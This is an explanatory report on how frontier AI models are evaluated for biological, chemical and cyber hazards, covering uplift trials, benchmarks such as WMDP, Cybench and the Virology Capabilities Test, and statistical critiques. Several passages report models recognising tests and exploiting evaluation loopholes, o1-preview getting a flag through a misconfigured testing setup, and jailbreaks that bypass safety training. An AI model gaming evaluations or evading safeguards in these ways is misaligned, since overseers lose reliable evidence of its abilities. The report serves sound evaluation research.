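# Measuring the biological, chemical and cyber hazards of frontier AI models: why the assessments are still immature

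## What a hazard assessment measures and what a reliable one would need

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. The companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new ones for skills that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations or "evals", check whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

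Developers already base decisions on these tests. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The companies were responding to uncertainty that the tests had not resolved, so the finding concerns the tests as much as the models.

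### Capability, hazard and risk

Capability is what a model can do, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Hazard is the harm that such an ability could enable. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first edition of the same review, defines risk the same way and hazard similarly, as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm.

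An evaluation measures only a model's capability. Estimating hazard also requires an argument about how that capability would contribute to an attack. Estimating risk requires facts that no test of a model can supply, such as how many people want to carry out an attack, whether they can buy the materials, and whether anyone would catch them. Capability and risk can also change independently. A more capable model may add little risk if its safeguards hold, and an unchanged model becomes riskier if someone steals a copy and removes the safeguards.

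*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on failures of control, distinguishes a system's ability from its propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully. It points out that success on a task is little evidence of when a system would attempt it. The distinction matters less for weapons and cyberattacks than elsewhere because a human attacker can supply the intention, so testers in this area have a fair reason to concentrate on ability.

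### The measuring chain, once through

A threat model is a stated scenario of harm that specifies who acts, with what skills and resources, and by what route. In an invented example, a developer worries about a person with a biology degree, little laboratory experience and a modest budget who works alone and wants to produce a dangerous agent. The threat model describes this person and the steps they would have to complete. The developer's biologists think the person would most likely get stuck when an experiment fails for no obvious reason.

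Nobody can test that by having volunteers make the agent, so the developer instead writes 100 questions about failures in harmless laboratory work. The model gets 45 right on the first run. The testers then remove its refusals, give it a search tool and allow several attempts at each question, and the score rises to 62. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and here it accounts for 17 of the 62 points.

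A model's score of 62 means little without a baseline, such as the scores of people working without the model. Suppose experienced laboratory scientists average 50 on the same questions, biology graduates with the internet average 25, and similar graduates with both the internet and the model average 45. The 20-point difference between the two groups of graduates is the uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Uplift is different from the model's own score. The model gets 62 alone, but graduates using it average only 45, perhaps because they phrase their questions badly or distrust good answers.

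Before the tests, the developer set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Suppose the threshold was "matches experienced scientists at diagnosing failed experiments", and the model has crossed it. The developer decides to release the model with a filter on biological questions. An outside tester (a government institute, nonprofit or firm that did not build the model) then repeats the measurement with its own questions.

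Each link depends on the ones before it. If the lone graduate's real obstacle is poor manual skill in the lab, even the most careful measurement of diagnostic skill will lead to a decision based on the wrong skill. Neither a better baseline nor an outside repeat of the same test will reveal the mistake.

A high score is also stronger evidence than a low one. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that success on a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failure sets no upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or further training. Ruling out a dangerous ability is therefore much harder than showing that a model has it. Barnett and Thiergart think no amount of extra testing can fix this as long as testers only observe behaviour. They make an important exception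 for misuse, where testers need only get more out of the model than the attackers could. How hard testers have to try therefore depends on the threat model. They could conceivably outdo an amateur, but it is doubtful that they could outdo a state with specialists and money.

### What makes a measurement a good one

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In a 2025 call for proposals on capability evaluations, the funder Open Philanthropy gave a practical version, that high scores should go with high real-world performance in the domain and low scores with poor performance. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement under similar conditions gives much the same result. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a quiz on the names of laboratory enzymes might give the same score every week but measure only recall.

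A test result has external validity if it holds outside the test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, says this can fail when the situation changes, from the test to real use, or when the test-taker changes. Burden's example of the second is Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a person completes a grid of symbols. People who do well on them tend to be good at handling new problems in general, but computer programs have beaten most people at the puzzles since the 1990s without having that general ability. An exam that sorts good virologists from bad ones may likewise fail to sort models, because people who pass it can usually do other things that the exam doesn't test, and a model that passes may not be able to. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a critique of AI testing in general, calls scores with this defect "internally consistent but externally invalid".

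Burden also distinguishes performance from capability, and a little notation helps. Write π for the system, μ for one particular task, and R(π, μ) for the result of one attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Performance on that task is the expected result,

ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)],

which is simply the success rate over many attempts. The usual headline score averages ψ over whatever tasks the authors of the test put in. Now suppose a system solves every maze up to 20 squares wide and none that is wider. On a test with 80 small mazes and 20 large ones it scores 80%. On a test with the proportions reversed it scores 20%. Nothing about the system has changed. "Solves mazes up to 20 squares wide" describes its capability, and that description survives any change in the mix.

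*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes the same point with a high jumper. Knowing that the athlete clears two metres is far more useful for predicting the next jump than knowing that 85% of past attempts succeeded. Hazard assessments likewise need to establish how difficult a task an AI model can manage. The threat model sets the level of capability required, and an average score over easy and hard questions leaves it unclear whether the AI model reaches that level.

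### The comparison with aviation

In *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (January 2024), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that AI evaluation was less mature than its users assumed. Apollo noted that company safety policies already relied on evaluations and that laws might soon do so. A company that stood to lose a great deal of money from a blocked release could challenge the evaluation result in court, and Apollo did not think current evaluations would withstand the scrutiny.

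Apollo's main example was the sensitivity of results to wording. Sclar and colleagues had found in 2023 that subtle changes in prompt formatting could change the accuracy of widely used open-source models by as much as 76 percentage points. Anthropic had reported shifts of about 5 points from changes as small as relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1). Apollo also cited competing results on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 with one prompting method and lost to it with another, and days later Microsoft used a third to put GPT-4 narrowly ahead of Gemini's record. The 76-point figure is an extreme case from models that are now old, and it would be wrong to apply it to the frontier models of December 2026. The MMLU example is more relevant today, because the ranking of two leading models depended on how much effort went into prompting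 each one.

Apollo compared this with the history of flight. In the first years of the twentieth century, pioneers were still trying to get aeroplanes to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, manufacturers, governments and others began to agree on basic standards. Landmarks included the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944. From about 1960, statistical analysis backed the standards, and authorities enforced detailed rules. Apollo placed dangerous-capability evaluation near the start of a similar process. Testers in a mature field could state what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, and whether a rerun would give the same result. They might also offer a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use.

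A reply came within weeks from a newsletter for researchers who study AI evaluation. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauded the call but had comments to add on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Burden made the fuller case that July, without directing it at Apollo: psychologists and students of animal behaviour have spent decades working out how to measure abilities that nobody can observe directly, and AI testers have mostly ignored them. Construct validity itself comes from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. Another of these tools is item response theory, which separates the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

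P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is ability and b is difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal the chance is 50%; when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit it is about 73%. This is one route from a percentage to the high jumper's two metres.

Burden acknowledges that the tools only partly transfer to AI models. Such methods estimate a test item's difficulty from the answers of a large population of similar test-takers, but only a handful of frontier models exist at any time, and it is unclear whether they form a population at all. Burden therefore prefers tests against a fixed standard. A danger threshold is such a standard, but setting one requires knowing how much ability is enough to cause harm.

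The reply seems right that suitable methods were available, but Apollo also seems right that evaluators made little use of them. More than two years later, *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), a textbook built on the older disciplines, still described a field with many results and comparatively little theory for producing and interpreting them. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) outlined a research programme for connecting frontier evaluations to the quantitative risk analysis that engineers use.

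The aviation comparison has a further problem that better statistics will not solve, which is that tests for some AI hazards can be checked against very few real events. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), some of them employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, stress in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that testing in other industries improved because people checked it against events. For example, a US database of adverse reactions helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and doctors adjusted doses for the group most affected. Cyberattacks leave some record, and security analysts already report criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools. Biological and chemical weapons have almost no such record, so testers have to rely on controlled trials with people, which were scarce at the time of Apollo's essay. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count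 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations had looked at the interaction between people and models by December 2023.

### The "evaluation gap"

The two International AI Safety Reports call this problem an "evaluation gap". In January 2025 Bengio wrote that the gap persisted for safety. Assessment methods were immature, and a model could pass current risk evaluations and still be unsafe. He attributed this to the breadth of possible risks, the limits of benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks), evaluators' lack of full access to models, and the difficulty of judging effects on society. As an example, he noted that users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release. This shows a failure to test safeguards, but it does not show whether anyone had misjudged the model's abilities.

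By February 2026 the term had widened. Bengio and colleagues now used it for the general finding that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They gave three reasons:

- Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model find the right answer by a shortcut.
- Good scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, with benchmark scores close to those of the originals.
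- No set of tests made in advance can anticipate every way of failing. Researchers got past some safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

None of these examples comes from a weapons test, so they show a general weakness but not how large it is in this area. Tests can also err in either direction. They can miss an ability, which would give false reassurance, but Bengio and colleagues observe elsewhere in the same review that benchmarks often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, which in a hazard assessment would mean a false alarm. The gap between test results and practical ability is therefore a reason to be cautious about conclusions in either direction, and is not by itself evidence that a model hides a dangerous skill.

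The 2026 edition gives a more pessimistic account of testing before release. It reports that reliable testing had become harder because models were more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### Tests of maturity

A developer's conclusion about a dangerous ability deserves trust to the extent that the assessment behind it meets six conditions.

- Valid tasks: the tasks cover the steps at which the people in the threat model would be likely to fail, and scores on them go with success at the real thing.
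- Full elicitation: the testers got at least as much out of the model as those attackers could.
- Known error: the developer states how far the result would move with other questions, other wordings and repeated runs, and how large an effect the test could have missed.
- Meaningful baselines: people with the relevant level of skill did the same tasks with adequate time, tools and incentives, and, where the claim concerns uplift, comparable people did them with and without the model.
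- Justified thresholds: the developer fixed the danger level before seeing the scores and can explain why serious harm becomes feasible there.
- Independent replication: an outside tester with sufficient access reached the same result, preferably with different tasks.

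## How dangerous capabilities were tested in 2023 and 2024

### Expert red-teaming

In early 2023, developers tested frontier models for weapons or cyber hazards mostly by giving specialists access before release. The specialists chatted with the models, tried to get harmful help from them, and reported the results. This is called expert red-teaming, after security exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker.

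OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, in fields that included chemistry, biorisk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. It reported the findings in its *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's tests and its conclusions about safety. The weapons testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 made research faster, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy, and OpenAI thought this would help people without scientific training most. But many answers were too vague to use or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of source code and draft realistic phishing emails, but was poor at turning a flaw into a working attack.

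Comparing GPT-4 with search engines was an early attempt to measure uplift. However, the system card's section on weapons does not report the number of questions, a scoring scale, or how often the model saved time, and OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the examples it printed. Red-teaming of this kind can establish that a model sometimes gives useful help. One tester told Murgia (2023) of the Financial Times that there was already a significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry with the model, and OpenAI used such findings to block the answers before release. But the red-teaming could not show how often the help was good enough to matter, or how much difference it would make.

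Anthropic took a more systematic approach, described in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023). Over six months, it spent more than 150 hours working with biosecurity experts on a version of its model without the monitoring used in its public products. The experts began with a threat model, reasoning that causing harm usually requires combining many accurate pieces of information, so a single alarming answer means little. They found that the model could sometimes produce detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas they studied but more often in others.

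In a mid-2023 post, Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology compared with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing, and worried that the danger could become real in two to three years. The post listed measuring the speed-up against a search engine as an important experiment still to run, so the claim was expert judgement. Outsiders could not check it because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive.

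### Two trials of attack planning

Two studies published in January 2024 added a proper comparison group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, had teams of three play malicious groups planning a biological attack. The study had twelve main teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model called "LLM A", and one had the internet and another model called "LLM B". The report does not name the models, which date from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

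Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined biological feasibility B and operational feasibility O into a viability score using the geometric mean,

V = √(B × O),

so that strength on one side could not fully make up for weakness on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37.

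The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point gap had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B did somewhat worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help with planning such an attack.

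The study makes a large benefit from model access unlikely, but it has too little data to rule out a modest one. A standard calculation from the reported team scores gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The makeup of a team also seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Three extra teams took part, all with model access. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they produced the worst and third-worst of all fifteen plans. The third was skilled at getting around refusals and produced the best plan. However, its chat logs suggested that the biological side of the plan owed more to careful reading of published research than to the model. The plan had also skipped a round of discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

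Refusals also made the result harder to interpret. LLM A declined many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, which is reasonable for studying a product but a poor way to find out what the underlying model can do. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that unrepresentative participants or limits in the design could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND had overstated its finding by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had studied only planning.

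OpenAI's trial was larger and tested people individually. According to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience took part, along with 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students given GPT-4 used the ordinary version. Everyone had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, which covered the knowledge needed at successive stages of creating a biological threat. The experts who graded the answers did not know who had used GPT-4.

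On a ten-point scale, the biologists with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than those without it. The students with access scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and described the finding as "at most a mild uplift".

### The dispute over the correction

By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Running many such tests will produce some false alarms, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. OpenAI tested every measure on every task in both groups. If that meant five measures, five tasks and two groups, there were 50 tests, and the cut-off fell from 5% to 0.1%. With only 25 people in each arm, few real effects would pass. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that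 the difference in total accuracy would have been significant as a single test without the correction.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argued that this footnote overturned the study's headline conclusion. The correction is meant for studies that try many comparisons and report whichever one works. Marcus thought a simple test was right here because the study had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 tries if each result were a coin flip. On one task, 4 of 25 biologists with the model reached the score that OpenAI had treated as concerning, compared with 1 of 25 without it.

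Marcus is right about the correction, but those last two arguments are weaker than they look. The five results are not independent, because the same people did all five tasks and a group that happened to contain better researchers would tend to do better on every one. A split of at least 4 to 1 would occur by chance about one time in six. The trial is probably best read as suggestive evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 helped trained biologists find information. Marcus wanted a larger group of experts and a single test specified in advance.

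The words "at most" are harder to defend, because OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. The trial therefore could not show that the uplift was small. OpenAI also noted that conventional statistics guard mainly against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger may do far more harm. The trial also does not show that experts gain more than students, because the two groups used different versions of the model and some students spent time trying to get past refusals.

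Even a clear gain in accuracy would have been hard to interpret, because nobody knew how many extra points on a written task would make an attack appreciably more likely. OpenAI found that dangerous information was already easier to get online than it had expected. It took this as a sign that the more likely bottlenecks were laboratory access and expertise, which its trial did not test.

### Question sets and hacking puzzles

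Trials with people are slow and expensive, while a set of questions with known answers costs little to run on every new model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (March 2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, introduced a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, written by experts at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts wrote about material closely related to the hazardous knowledge, such as its precursors and components. The benchmark was also meant to test whether developers could make a model forget this material while keeping its general ability.

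WMDP tests models for knowledge that a weapon-maker would also need. It is a safe proxy for a dangerous task, and a high score does not show that a model can guide anyone through a weapons project. A low score can also mislead. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023), in a later revision, reports that GPT-4 scored 69% on the chemistry questions, but 43% inside a safety system with instructions to answer hazardous questions at random. The instructions lowered the score, but the underlying model still had the knowledge.

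Models' scores on the test have since come close to saturation, the point at which they are too high to distinguish between models or rule anything out. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the openly downloadable Llama 4 Maverick scores 86.4% on the biology questions and 76.5% on the chemistry questions. Developers still run the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes the chemistry questions but cautions that they test relevant knowledge, not the ability to develop or use a weapon.

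Also in March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, one of the first broad sets of such tests from a large developer. They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity skills, the ability to spread and sustain themselves, and the ability to reason about their own situation. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. They graded each area from 0 to 4, which made progress between models easy to follow. But they did not decide beforehand which grade would count as dangerous, so it was unclear what a grade implied for release.

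Some of the cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, a standard hacking contest in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. These puzzles suit automatic testing because the player either finds the text or doesn't. The Gemini models could solve only some of the easier ones.

In August 2024 Zhang and colleagues released *Cybench*, a set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles from four professional-level competitions. They measured each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve it. The best model solved 17.5% of the puzzles unaided, and no model solved one that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes. The hardest had taken nearly 25 hours. Unlike real intrusions, these puzzles are known to have a solution and usually involve only one contained target.

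### The o1 system card

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 system card* brought together most of the methods developed by then. Under its Preparedness Framework, one of the first company safety frameworks, OpenAI rated each hazard low, medium, high or critical, and could not release a model rated high until safeguards had lowered the rating.

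OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. It ran the model on more than a hundred capture-the-flag puzzles, with twelve attempts at each. A near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school puzzles, none of the university ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. Most of the solutions to the harder puzzles were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one attempt, a bug stopped the target system from starting, and the model got the hidden text anyway through a misconfigured part of OpenAI's testing setup. The score therefore did not quite measure the skills the puzzles were designed to test, though the shortcuts are not reassuring in themselves, because attackers take them too.

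The version OpenAI released did better, solving 43.0% of the high-school puzzles and 7.3% of the professional ones. So the card's main figures were for a somewhat weaker model than the one the public got. Zvi made a harsher version of this complaint in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, about the card OpenAI (2024) issued on 5 December for the full o1.

OpenAI rated the biological risk medium. It judged that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills which a model cannot replace. The evidence that the model could help experts was fairly strong. OpenAI asked 44 biologists to compare answers from several models with good answers that human experts had written using the internet. The biologists preferred the answers from o1-preview without safeguards to the experts'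 answers 72% of the time on accuracy and 74% of the time on how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory. Nobody carried out the procedures to check these judgements. Six other biologists used the model for a week and all found it significantly useful beyond the internet, but there was no control group.

By this point, human experts no longer outperformed models on written answers about biological threats. The claim that models did not yet give novices meaningful help depended on laboratory skill, which OpenAI had not finished measuring. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been studying since July how GPT-4o, an earlier model, could help people with standard laboratory tasks. OpenAI released o1-preview before it had results from its work with Los Alamos, and used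 written tests as an early indicator.

### Righetti's criticism

In November 2024, Luca Righetti examined each of those written tests in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Righetti worked at Open Philanthropy, which had funded two of the tests, but wrote in a personal capacity. He argued that a test can support a claim of safety only if the model clearly fails it and it is clearly easier than the dangerous task.

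The reasoning is the same as with a swimming test. Someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the Channel, but someone who fails to win an Olympic final may still be able to swim a length. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) wrote more formally that success on the proxy must be necessary for success on the dangerous task. If an attacker could succeed without the proxy skill, a model's failure on the proxy is weak evidence that it could not help with the dangerous task. They observed that developers' safety plans assumed this condition held, and proposed that regulators require companies to state and justify the assumption.

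The table gives the scores for a near-final, safeguards-off o1-preview, with the expert scores that Righetti was able to find.

| Multiple-choice test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 74.5% | about 79%, with the internet |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% | not reported |
| Planning DNA cloning experiments | 39.4% | about 60%, with specialist software |

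The released model did not clearly fail the first test. It scored 81%, slightly above the experts, but OpenAI's card did not mention the experts' score. The second test covered practical know-how that published papers leave out. OpenAI gave no human score for it, so the model's 69% could have been far below expert level or about equal to it. Righetti pointed out that well-known tests of this sort contain many flawed questions. By one count, only 43% of the virology questions in a widely used academic exam were free of errors, and even an expert could not get close to 100% on a test like that.

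Only the cloning test showed a clear gap, and the evidence for it was thin. The 39.4% score represents 13 right answers out of 33, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 56%. The larger problem is that the test may have been too hard. Its makers designed it to see whether models could help professional biologists with new research, and some weapons would need no cloning, so a model might fail the test and still give a beginner useful guidance.

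OpenAI had also tested the model on its own, without the specialist software that the human experts used. Soon afterwards, the US government's AI Safety Institute added such software in a pilot study and saw no clear effect on the cloning questions, which counts somewhat against Righetti's argument. But he had another reason to think that a model's score on its own could understate how much it helps people. In earlier OpenAI results, novices using GPT-4 raised their scores on long biological questions from 20–30% to 50–70%, yet GPT-4o alone later scored close to zero on what appeared to be the same test. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between.

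None of this shows that o1-preview was dangerous. Righetti claimed only that the published tests could not show whether it was, and on the evidence in the card he was right. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough for an outsider to see this.

### The end of "worse than experts"

RAND and OpenAI compared people with and without a model and found no significant difference. Most other safety claims in 2023 and 2024 rested on models doing worse than experts on proxy tasks. That is a good argument as long as the gap is wide. A model that cannot find an obvious mistake in a routine protocol is unlikely to be much use to a struggling novice, and a few bad test questions would hardly change that conclusion.

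In September 2024, o1-preview matched experts at finding errors in biology protocols and beat them in written comparisons, so the case for safety could no longer rest on models knowing less than experts. By March 2025, Anthropic had also reported expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), though it still judged its models to be below the level of substantial danger. The case for safety now depended on the belief that written knowledge is not enough without practice at the bench. That belief may be correct, but a written test cannot confirm it. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute it in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge can give a false sense of security. Part of their evidence is an extremist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.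 This shows that such a person can succeed, but a single case from chemistry is not enough to estimate how many would.

The argument lasted longer in cybersecurity. Models still failed most professional-level puzzles at the end of 2024, and in March 2025 Anthropic rated their skills at roughly undergraduate level, in some cases higher.

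## Written tests of biological skill

Question sets that a computer can grade are the most common biological test of frontier models. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, found that these question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers can repeat them on every new model, and outsiders can compare the results across companies. How well a score indicates danger depends on how the test's designers derived the questions from a threat model.

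### From a threat to a set of questions

Test designers begin by dividing the path to harm into stages. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), lists stages from information gathering and biological design through procurement, synthesis, testing and scale-up to release. Testing every stage is impractical, so test designers have to judge which skills hold an attacker back. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rest on two such judgements. One is that novices who want to make a known agent are probably limited by their wet-lab skills (those needed in a physical laboratory), especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The other is that experts who want to make something new are probably limited by their ability to come up with ideas and design the pathogen. OpenAI has a separate group of tests for each.

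The choice of stage matters because the chances of success multiply. Suppose an attacker has to get through five stages, with an 80% chance at each of the first four and a 20% chance at the last. The overall chance is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.08.

If a model raises the chance of success at the last stage to 0.8, the overall chance quadruples, from about 0.08 to 0.33. A test of any other stage would miss this change. Such a test could also cause a false alarm, because a model that made success at one of the first four stages certain would appear dangerous but would raise the overall chance only from about 0.08 to 0.10.

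The calculation assumes that success at one stage does not change the chance of success at the next. That is probably wrong, because someone who is good at one kind of laboratory work tends to be good at others. In the extreme case, the one person in five who can manage the last stage can also manage all the rest, and the overall chance is 20% instead of 8%. The calculation also allows only one try per stage. Someone who could make five independent tries at the last stage would get through it about 67% of the time. This is a good reason to test troubleshooting, because that skill makes a second try more likely to succeed than the first.

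Once test designers have chosen a skill, they need a harmless way to test it. For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used, and changed several steps of any that came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which someone makes a realistic mistake and gets a bad result. The test-taker has to find the mistake and correct it. After other experts reviewed the questions, 156 remained, covering 52 procedures. Twelve more scientists took the test, and OpenAI compares models with the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 48.4%.

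### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the most informative of the widely used tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in 2025. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. Test-takers get credit only if they pick every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024.

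The questions deal with practical work, such as growing cells, isolating viruses and finding out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose virology methods that serve both legitimate research and misuse, and left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. It also tried to write questions whose answers nobody could simply look up.

Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, answering questions in their own specialties with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the post that announced the test. Later models have scored higher.

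| Test-taker | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average | 22.1% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 55.8% |

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. Differences of two or three points between recent models mean little because evaluators calculate scores differently. Anthropic reports the best score among several versions of Claude Opus 5, while SecureBio's score of 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra excludes the questions the model refused.

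A score of 22% understates the experts' ability. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors, would get full credit on about 22% of five-statement questions. By the same arithmetic, o3's score corresponds to judging about 85% of statements correctly, and Claude Opus 5's to about 90%. The models are clearly ahead, but all-or-nothing marking turns a moderate lead on each statement into a doubling of the score.

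The comparison with experts also depends on few people, most of whom answered only part of the test. Such rankings can be unreliable. On SecureBio's World Class Bio, a set of 96 free-answer questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, the only expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions. Still, a better baseline would be unlikely to reverse the VCT result, because the experts answered questions in their own specialties while the models had to cover everything. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model beats every expert on VCT, on World Class Bio and on two companion tests, one of general molecular biology and one of work with especially worrying pathogens.

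### LAB-Bench, saturation and leaked questions

The research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in 2024 to measure how useful a model is to ordinary biologists. Its multiple-choice questions cover finding and reading papers, interpreting figures, using databases, handling DNA sequences, correcting laboratory procedures and planning cloning experiments. OpenAI compared o1-preview with experts on the last two parts in 2024. Models have since passed the human score on cloning too, although *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning that the human scores for cloning have limitations.

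Ho and Berg think LAB-Bench is a poor guide to weapons risk. Its troubleshooting questions start from a published procedure with an error added. Real mistakes may look quite different, and an attacker could read the correct version. Ho and Berg rate VCT well above both LAB-Bench and WMDP, an older set of questions on weapons-related knowledge.

The multiple-choice format also inflates models' scores. *LABBench2*, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require a written answer and often a search for the right document first. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the matching parts of the original. Scores also fell when OpenAI converted 108 LAB-Bench troubleshooting questions to short answers. The released o1-preview had scored 81% on the multiple-choice version in 2024, slightly above the experts. GPT-6 Astra, two years newer, scores 41%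 on the short-answer version, or 45% if its refusals count as correct. Both figures are below the 80th percentile among 19 scientists, which is 54%, so the 2024 result was not proof of expert-level troubleshooting.

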